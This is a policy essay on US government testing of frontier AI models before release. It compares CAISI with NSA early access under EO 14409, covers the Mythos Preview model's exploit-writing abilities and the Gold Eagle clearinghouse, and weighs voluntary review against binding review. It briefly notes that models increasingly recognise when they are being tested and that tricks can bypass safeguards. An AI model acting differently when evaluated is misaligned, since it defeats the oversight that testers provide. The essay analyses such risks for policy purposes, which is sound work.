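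A thorough test requires a company to hand over things it would normally hide, such as a model without safeguards or the design of its filters. The company's lawyers will ask what the government might do with them. According to Egan and colleagues, one frontier developer was reportedly advised by lawyers not to work with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments, because the results might expose it to liability and regulation. That work was voluntary, and lawyers would presumably give such advice more often if the tester could fine the company. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on a roundtable of about 80 people from government, industry and research, records a similar concern. Panellists wanted secure channels for companies to report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses".

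A trusted institute could also pass warnings between competing companies. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what companies can tell each other, and proposed the institute as a "trusted intermediary". For instance, if testers found that the same trick bypassed the safeguards on two companies' models, they could warn a third company without revealing how the first two had built their safeguards.

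CAISI describes its role in similar terms. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, and NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements". NIST said when it announced the first agreements in 2024 that it had worked on measurement for more than 120 years. This tradition is attractive because a measuring office, unlike an agency that hopes to use the model, gains nothing from a high or low reading. A civilian office can probably also compare methods with foreign partners more easily than a spy agency can. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Japan, Canada, Kenya and Australia among the founding members of an international network of such institutes.

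The UK AI Security Institute says its tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene" and are not "government safety certificates". Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they find none, they may have asked the wrong questions. A certificate would hide that difference and let a company blame the state when something went wrong.

### What think tanks have recommended

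The most detailed American proposal, by Egan and colleagues, would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the federal government and give it $59.2 million a year. In the 2025 financial year CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Pay is part of the problem, since the best-paid post under NIST's budget for AI evaluations paid $164,000, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares.

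They also want the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access breaks down. Under that plan, developers could not deploy a model with dangerous dual-use abilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This fallback would go well beyond a right to examine the model and would be close to preclearance.

In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino are more concerned with when testing happens. Companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Agreements about "pre-deployment" testing seem to cover only models intended for public release, so Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models as well. They also want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

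Other proposals are less specific about the institution. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), another CNAS report, recommends strengthening evaluation of AI's hacking abilities, including the government's own capabilities and legal authority in this area. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, wants closer ties between AI companies and the national security establishment. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he argued that national security should have a leading place in discussions about what companies release.

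| Proposal | Who would get access | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The institute itself | Before and after release | Advice only |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | CAISI, as the lead agency for AI risks | Before deployment | Voluntary, with a plan for compulsory testing in reserve |
| ChinaTalk interview with Danzig, 2025 | National security officials | While companies decide what to release | Collaboration, or regulation if that fails |
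| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | "Relevant agencies", with outside testers where appropriate | No fixed stage | The government's own testing capacity and trusted reporting channels |
| Rosen and Covino, 2026 | CAISI | During internal use, even if the company plans no release | Negotiated agreements, with CAISI established in law |

Neither Rosen and Covino nor Egan and colleagues propose a fixed number of days for a test. EO 14409 sets a limit of 30 days, down from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. A time limit suits a check on a finished product, but it fits poorly with Rosen and Covino's proposal that testers follow a model while the company is already using it.

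### Why the advice recurs under different forecasts

People who disagree about how quickly AI will advance often agree that the government should be able to test it. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in September 2025, participants considered forecasts of human-level general AI ranging from within the decade to 10 or 20 years away, and some thought the concept too vague to forecast. They still converged on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whichever forecast proved right. The organisers' list of options included an independent government capacity to test models.

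If AI progresses quickly, an institute with trained staff and working agreements will give officials some warning, and they could not build one in the middle of a crisis. If progress is slow, the institute will have cost a modest amount, and some of its skills will still be useful because agencies will buy AI systems and criminals will misuse them. Danzig is sceptical that general AI will arrive as a single event, but he wants the government to build expertise and relationships with the companies now. In a RAND study, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) likewise advise officials to prepare for AI-run cyberattacks, although nobody knows exactly when they will come or what they will look like.

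Past forecasts give this reasoning some support. In one survey, most expert virologists expected no AI model to beat a top team at troubleshooting laboratory work until after 2030. By 2025, according to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best virologists and outscored 94% of experts. Withers's 2024 commentary on NSM-25, in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, had already called it reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even where current models were disappointing. Withers welcomed the memorandum's demand for an "enduring capability" for testing rather than another one-off report.

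The $59.2 million proposed for CAISI looks small beside the industry, at about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. But testing also takes up the company's staff time, may delay a launch, and creates another place from which secrets can leak.

The agreement on testing is also weaker than it looks. People with different forecasts can all support testing partly because the proposal leaves open what the government should do with a bad result. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of general AI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who expected a decisive advantage for whoever reached general AI first wanted an aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures.

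### What a test is worth: an invented example

Some made-up numbers show why that omission matters. The value of a test is

p × d × a × L − C

where p is the chance that a model has a serious hazard nobody has noticed, and d is the chance that the test finds it. The third factor, a, is the chance that the finding changes the release. L is the loss that the change avoids, and C is the cost of the test, including any delay. L and C could be in millions of dollars.

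Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.5, a = 0.5, L = 1,000 and C = 5. The test then avoids an expected loss of 12.5 and costs 5, for a net value of 7.5. If the company usually ignores the testers and a drops to 0.1, the avoided loss falls to 2.5 and the net value to −2.5, even though the testers' work is just as good. With the other values unchanged, the test has a positive net value only if a is above 0.2.

The table keeps L and C the same and varies the other three.

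| Invented case | p | d | a | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The company usually ignores findings | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| Serious hazards are five times rarer | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| A lenient tester misses or plays down more hazards | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Companies obey a feared tester but show it very little | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

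The case with rarer hazards weakens the claim that testing is worthwhile under any forecast. Someone who puts the probability of a hazard (p) at 0.01 should reject this test unless its cost (C) falls or the possible loss (L) is larger than 1,000. The "no regrets" argument therefore depends on the size of C and L as well as on uncertainty. It is more convincing for keeping a small expert staff than for delaying every launch by a month.

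The last row supports the argument for a body without a veto. Companies do what a feared tester asks nine times out of ten, but they show it so little that the test loses money. This result assumes that companies can hide things from a tester they fear. A legal right to full access might raise both d and a, though this is part of the dispute over binding powers.

The formula also leaves out what the government can do by itself. Suppose that whenever the company ignores a finding, officials can still use the warning to avoid a loss of 200, perhaps by getting hospitals to patch their software. If a is 0.1, this adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 200, or 4.5, and raises the value of the test from −2.5 to 2. An institute with no influence over the company can still be worth having if its findings reach the people who run the defences.

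Real tests may do worse than the example on both d and a. Rosen and Covino list several weaknesses in current methods, including that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute calls model evaluation a new and rapidly evolving science. The value of a is probably low under the American framework of August 2026, which reportedly brings in officials shortly before release. Access during internal use, as Rosen and Covino propose, would probably increase this value more than a longer test just before launch.

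### Does dependence on goodwill make testers lenient?

Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model. Egan and colleagues, who support CAISI, acknowledge that its success depends on good relations with developers. Even an honest tester might soften a report's wording, or accept five days for work that needs twenty, because a harsh report could lead the developer to withhold its next model.

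One reply is that civil servants, unlike commercial auditors, are not paid by the companies they examine. That removes the financial motive to please those companies, but some pressure remains because an institute that loses access to new models loses most of its purpose.

A better reply is that companies often want a tough test. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that work with the two institutes had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. A company that wants to find such weaknesses before its customers do has no reason to prefer a lenient tester. This argument is convincing for faults that engineers can fix before launch, but less so for a finding that should delay the launch by three months, because the company's interests then differ from the tester's.

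Defenders can also point out that testing could become compulsory. The British AI minister defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Egan and colleagues want their plan for compulsory testing ready for the same reason. A company that expects legislation if it withdraws from voluntary testing has a motive to tolerate criticism.

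But the institute is poorly placed to notice or report that voluntary access is failing. It cannot report on a model it has never heard of, and a public complaint would damage the relationship it depends on. Egan and colleagues partly address this problem by also recommending legal protection for employees who report dangers, since employees know what a company has held back. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to provide such protection, but it had made no further progress by that November.

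Outsiders cannot easily check for leniency either. The British institute keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. When an institute reports no serious problem, or reports nothing, readers cannot tell whether the model was safe or the test was lenient. The defence against the charge of leniency therefore holds for faults that a company would want to fix anyway. For findings that would delay a launch, it relies on the threat of compulsion, which neither government has yet written into law.

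## The case for giving security agencies first access

Supporters of giving security agencies first access argue that a civilian institute could describe a dangerous model perfectly and still leave the country's networks as easy to break into as before. If a model finds software flaws faster than people can, an attacker who obtains it can get into systems that were safe the previous week, unless defenders have already used it to repair them. Supporters conclude that the agencies that know the most sensitive networks should have such a model as early as possible.

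Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May 2026 that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). In a June letter, Senator Budd's office praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and warned that foreign states could steal American models or corrupt their training data. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, spoke of "a wartime footing" for patching vulnerabilities when the White House (2026) launched its clearinghouse for software flaws in July.

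Himes shows that the NSA needs such a model, but not that it needs the model before everyone else. The case for first access depends mainly on classified systems, which no outside company may scan. In the June exercise, Mythos found vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours, which is good evidence that those systems need scanning.

### How Mythos Preview changed the debate

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of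 code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

After finding a software flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

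The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. A government that watched only products sold for security work would have missed this ability, which is a good argument for looking at every frontier model early.

Anthropic limited the release because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to favour defenders eventually, but thought attackers might gain more in the short term if developers released the models carelessly. So Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, this time including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

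Anthropic had a commercial interest in this story, and the security writer Bruce Schneier disputed part of it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that the company withheld the details. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, and Britain's institute also found a step up over earlier models. These judgments are compatible. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, defenders could have done much of their repair work with models already on sale, while the new danger was that attackers could more easily exploit the flaws they had.

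Access to Mythos Preview was uneven within the American government. In April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA did not have it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and the Treasury and the National Cyber Director were negotiating for wider civilian access. The NSA had access even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, which banks and power companies look to for help setting their security priorities, had lost more than a third of its staff.

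How early an agency got access depended on its contacts with one company and on that company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Supporters of a planned scheme could reasonably say this was the problem they wanted to solve. Nextgov/FCW described the model as a major catalyst for the discussions that led to EO 14409.

### From early access to repaired software

The defensive plan works roughly as follows.

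1. A developer gives the government a covered frontier model, up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
2. Specialists use it to scan important software. When Carlini and colleagues did this, they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies of it then examined different files, starting with the likeliest.
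3. Other people check the findings. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as severe. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, found that 91% were real and that 62% were as severe as the model had estimated.
4. A clearinghouse removes duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent, and brings them to people who can write a patch. It then helps to distribute the patch.
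5. Trusted partners receive the model and scan their own systems. A software company can search its private source code, which the government normally does not have.
6. The developer releases the model, ideally after the most important systems have their patches.

The White House calls the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build its platform for taking in reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch on 14 July, it was already receiving and checking reports of flaws, but its administrators were still working on a way to pass them on without leaks. This gap is serious because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

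Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day. The initiative also depended on a 2015 law on sharing security information that was due to expire in September 2026, and an official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to patch first.

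### How long the head start lasts

The head start is the time between defenders getting a model and attackers getting one of similar ability. It is useful only if defenders can find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it within that time.

In a hypothetical case, the NSA receives a model on 1 September, finds a flaw on the 5th and spends a week checking it. According to Anthropic's update, severe flaws take two weeks on average to patch, so the patch is ready on 26 September. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details so that users can update, here until 10 November. The government's 30 days end on 1 October. If general release follows two weeks later, on 15 October, the patch will be available, but many users will not have installed it.

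An earlier draft of EO 14409 had a 90-day period, which in this example would last until 30 November and cover the whole repair. Trump rejected the draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that companies could comply with a 30-day period without delaying their releases. Sacks is probably right that more companies will volunteer for 30 days than for 90. But in 30 days, defenders can fix only the flaws they find in the first days, and only where users update quickly.

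The two-week average is also probably too optimistic, because it presumably covers only patched flaws. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent, but acknowledged that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, using another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

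Most of the documented repairs came from companies and software projects working on their own code, which weakens the claim that the government should go first. They cannot use a model during a month when only the government has it. Giving the government first access makes most sense for protecting its own networks. For everyone else's software, supporters would do better to argue for a short government period followed quickly by access for many partners.

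Any rival developer can end the head start by releasing a comparable model without restrictions. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI also planned to restrict its model to a small set of companies, so this did not immediately help attackers. In June, however, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The British finding that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

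If the lead shrinks from a year to four months, defenders have to choose which flaws to repair. They might patch the software that runs power stations and leave an obscure office program until later. They can also protect vulnerable machines without a patch by disconnecting them or restricting who can reach them. Releasing a patch carries its own risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before users had widely installed the repair. Distributing patches quickly therefore matters as much as finding flaws early, and early access does little to speed up repairs at a hospital that updates its computers twice a year.

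### The contest with the Commerce Department

In May 2026, before Trump signed the order, officials disagreed sharply about who should lead the testing. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku). The national cyber director had proposed a centre for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, but Commerce officials opposed the proposal.

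The argument for the intelligence agencies was that they already had deep expertise in hacking, AI and threats from foreign states. Mythos had just made hacking the most urgent risk, and the NSA could test a model against secret networks and methods. Commerce's side could answer that CAISI had been testing models since 2024 and had agreements with the leading companies. Some of Gold's sources in *‘It feels like early COVID’* considered CAISI the only agency with the right staff for the work, and expected the NSA's rules on sensitive information to complicate it. However, CAISI had only about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

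Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought that the intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models but should not control the process. AI companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. This seems the better argument, because the defensive case for the NSA is strong where the danger is hacking but gives no reason to put the agency in charge of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

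Gold reports that, before the order was ready, the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of the May agreements because the notice would conflict with the order. It also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies. The NSA's supporters in Congress had not asked for Commerce to be excluded. Himes wanted the department to have a role, and Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible.

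The contest continued after the order. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The plan did not include CISA, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Later that month, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for independent testing and more use of AI in defence, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

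### Would the NSA keep flaws open?

The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. The two often run the same software, so a patch that protects an American hospital also closes a way into a Chinese ministry. An agency with first access to a model like Mythos could find a valuable flaw, tell nobody, and use it. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes the chief AI officer of the military's hacking command, which shares a campus with the NSA, as saying the military's purpose is partly to be "a little bit more dangerous".

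The best-known warning is the case of EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Hackers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many machines did not have it, and in May criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

Supporters can answer that the government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. In November 2017 the White House published a charter for this procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several departments, including Commerce and the Treasury, weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the harm of leaving it unpatched. The charter favours disclosure in most cases. However, the deliberations are largely secret, the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with private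 partners can restrict what the government discloses.

A newer answer is that AI makes secret flaws less worth keeping. If one model finds a flaw overnight, a rival's model may find it a month later, and the NSA would have left American systems exposed in return for only a few weeks of spying. Trusted partners will also search the same software and report what they find, whatever the NSA prefers. This argument is fairly good for popular software over several months. It is weaker during the government's 30 days, when partners might not have the model yet, and for software that matters mainly to a foreign target. A few weeks can also be long enough for an intelligence operation.

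The Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be a more convincing safeguard if agencies had to use it. The order puts the Treasury in charge of it and gives the NSA only a consulting role, but the text the White House published doesn't require agencies to send it the flaws they find during early access. Requiring them to do so within, say, seven days would largely meet the objection, but it would also remove some of the NSA's reasons for wanting the model first.

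## Voluntary access or power to block a release

Under EO 14409, a developer can decline the government's review, or take part, learn that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway. Critics in Congress and advocacy groups conclude that reviewing models is not oversight if the government cannot block their release. Their opponents, including White House adviser David Sacks, fear that even a voluntary review will become a licensing requirement.

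A government can have the right to examine a model without having the right to stop its release. People on both sides of the debate often treat these two powers as one, although several objections to blocking a release apply only weakly to requiring developers to give access.

### The case for binding review

Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, said the order still let companies "release powerful models to the public without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also complained that it gave no clear guidance on what to do if testers found a threat.

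A voluntary scheme will probably miss the developers it most needs to reach. A company with weak safeguards has more reason to refuse than one with good safeguards, which loses little by giving officials access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. By May 2026, NIST had announced testing agreements with five developers, not including Meta.

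A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made a similar argument to Senate leaders on 16 September. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories cited whistleblower accounts and incidents involving AI agents over the summer. They wanted compulsory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

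Competition strengthens the case for making the scheme mandatory. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the voluntary scheme but accepted that a company that takes part will launch later than one that does not. If every American developer had to wait, careful developers would no longer lose customers to careless American rivals, though they would still be at a disadvantage against Chinese developers.

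Voluntary testing can also reassure people for no good reason. A critic quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* warned that without a structure for acting on findings, the process might not materially reduce risk. A bank that hears the NSA has examined a model may assume the agency was satisfied, when the agency may have found something alarming and had no way to act on it.

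The idea is popular even among Republicans. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll. The question about blocking presupposed that someone had already done the hard part of identifying which models were a threat.

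### The case against preclearance

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might allow advanced models to be released only after they had been "proven safe", as it does with drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds with the history of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

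The essay blames the officials' incentives. People notice when an approved drug kills a patient, but few notice the patients who die waiting for approval, so officials keep their jobs more safely by being cautious. The same would presumably apply to an official who delayed a model that might have helped diagnose diseases or find software flaws.

The essay's comparison of timescales is less convincing. It compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay in use. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes research and clinical trials. A 30-day review, even a compulsory one, would be a very different burden.

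Longer reviews also mean more models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing an average of six models at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. An office with about 30 staff, like CAISI, might manage two, but with six it would have to rush the tests or keep companies waiting.

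Other opponents worry more about government power than about delay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026) argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission to release a model, and that models are more like publications than medicines. The Cato Institute expects an AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. It cites the White House's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, days after the president signed an order that disclaimed licensing.

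That example shows that officials will use such power when they have it. But they used it without a licensing law, so the lack of one did not protect Anthropic. A statute with deadlines and a right of appeal might have protected the company better.

The argument about speech rests on the American rule against prior restraint, which rarely lets the government stop a publication in advance. Courts have not settled how far the rule applies to AI models. A test of whether a model can break into a network would probably be easier to defend than a review of the opinions it expresses.

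Drug-style approval also fits frontier AI badly in several technical respects, according to Carpenter (2024). A regulator would struggle to define the product, since developers keep changing their models. It would also face harms whose probability nobody can reliably estimate, whereas a drug trial tests a known treatment against a known disease. These problems count heavily against requiring a company to prove its model safe, but much less against requiring it to give the government access.

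### How 90 days became 30

By 20 May 2026 the White House had the 90-day version of the order ready to sign. According to Kahn, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged the President to go further and have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

The White House invited company leaders to a ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May but called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks had told Trump that companies were cooperating anyway, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)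 explained the cancellation more simply, saying Trump "just hates regulation".

Accounts differ on who else intervened. Several outlets reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump against the order. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to the President only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The article also mentions reports that technology companies wanted the 90 days cut to 14.

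White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some people involved wanted to make the framework mandatory. Sacks got a voluntary one with a 30-day limit, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House announced the same day that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", Fortune (2026) reported.

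The draft that Gizmodo printed is almost identical to the order in the Federal Register, and the clause against licensing is the same word for word. Apart from the shorter period, the main change is that the order requires the lead officials to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, while the draft named only the director.

This makes it harder to tell how much the clause mattered to the order's opponents. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for it. If so, they had secured it before the ceremony, and it did not satisfy Sacks in May. But *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that Sacks relied on it in June, writing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause is weaker than that, since Congress could still create such a regime and a later president could drop the clause.

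Frazier and Rozenshtein thought cancelling the order was a mistake even from its opponents' point of view. Officials would still want access to powerful models and would get it through private deals, with no stable rules. After a serious attack, a government without a settled procedure would hurriedly improvise one, which would probably be harsher. The export controls that followed in June fit this prediction fairly well, although the order was in force by then.

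### A label that developers cannot decline

Developers can decline the review but not the NSA's label, as Koopman complained in Breaking Defense. The label triggers no penalty, and its effect depends on how other people use it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become "de facto standards of care". Suppose a company declines the review for a covered model and a criminal later uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would ask why the company had refused a precaution that its competitors accepted. An insurer might ask the same question before the launch. A company could therefore feel bound to take part even if no official had threatened it.

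*Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls the scheme a licensing regime in practice, because no sensible company would refuse the President. It also quotes Chilson, who points out that the scheme sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, or for the government to comment on the choice of trusted partners. If the NSA took 20 days before a 30-day review and the government took 14 days after it, the whole process would last 64 days. Chilson still thought the order might improve on the informal arrangements that preceded it.

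Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also saw the order as groundwork for licensing and doubted that spy agencies could make a model safer in 30 days. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond worried more about secrecy than licensing and wanted CAISI to run the tests.

### Compulsion in Europe, China and the American states

The European Union has the broadest powers of access outside China. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if the office is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can require access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

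The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. It gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model in Europe, and these powers mainly concern models already on the market. They would have addressed part of Beyer's complaint, because a company could not refuse an evaluation and the Commission could act on a bad result, though customers might have been using the model for months by then.

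China has come closer to requiring a licence for release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for public services that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes preclearance, argues that the system began as a light requirement that applied after launch. Regulators later withheld approval until a model satisfied them on safety and political content.

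The institute presents this as a warning about where vetting in Washington could lead. The warning about drift is fair, but the Chinese government openly sets out to control political speech. A law limiting American testers to named dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, would be a better safeguard than having no review.

American state laws require companies to disclose information and, in one case, to undergo audits, but they do not give state testers access to the models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Companies that break their published commitments face fines, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers in November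 2026. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with foreign rules and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment, and steps to reduce the risk. Government testing before release is not one of them. Laws of this kind let the public catch a company breaking its commitments, most of which the company still writes itself.

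### The bills before Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed stronger measures, which differ a good deal in what they would compel.

| Proposal | Central requirement | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|
| S.2938, Senator Josh Hawley, September 2025 | Compulsory testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance | Energy Department |
| S.5061, Senator Mark Warner, 2026 | Access at least 21 days before a model enters commerce | NSA |
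| FRONTIER Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, July 2026 | Independent audits by licensed evaluators, and transparency reports | Commerce Department |
| Draft by Senate negotiators, September 2026 | Proof of reasonable precautions on request, and a power to block unsafe models | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October 2026 | Checks by registered evaluators, and a court order to block a model | Commerce Department and a federal court |

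Hawley's bill would require the testing programme to be running within 90 days of becoming law, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* contrasts Warner's bill with EO 14409. Warner's bill would require companies to give the NSA access, though it would require nine days less than the order's maximum. This answers the complaint that companies can decline to take part, but a duty to give access does not by itself oblige a company to act on what the NSA finds.

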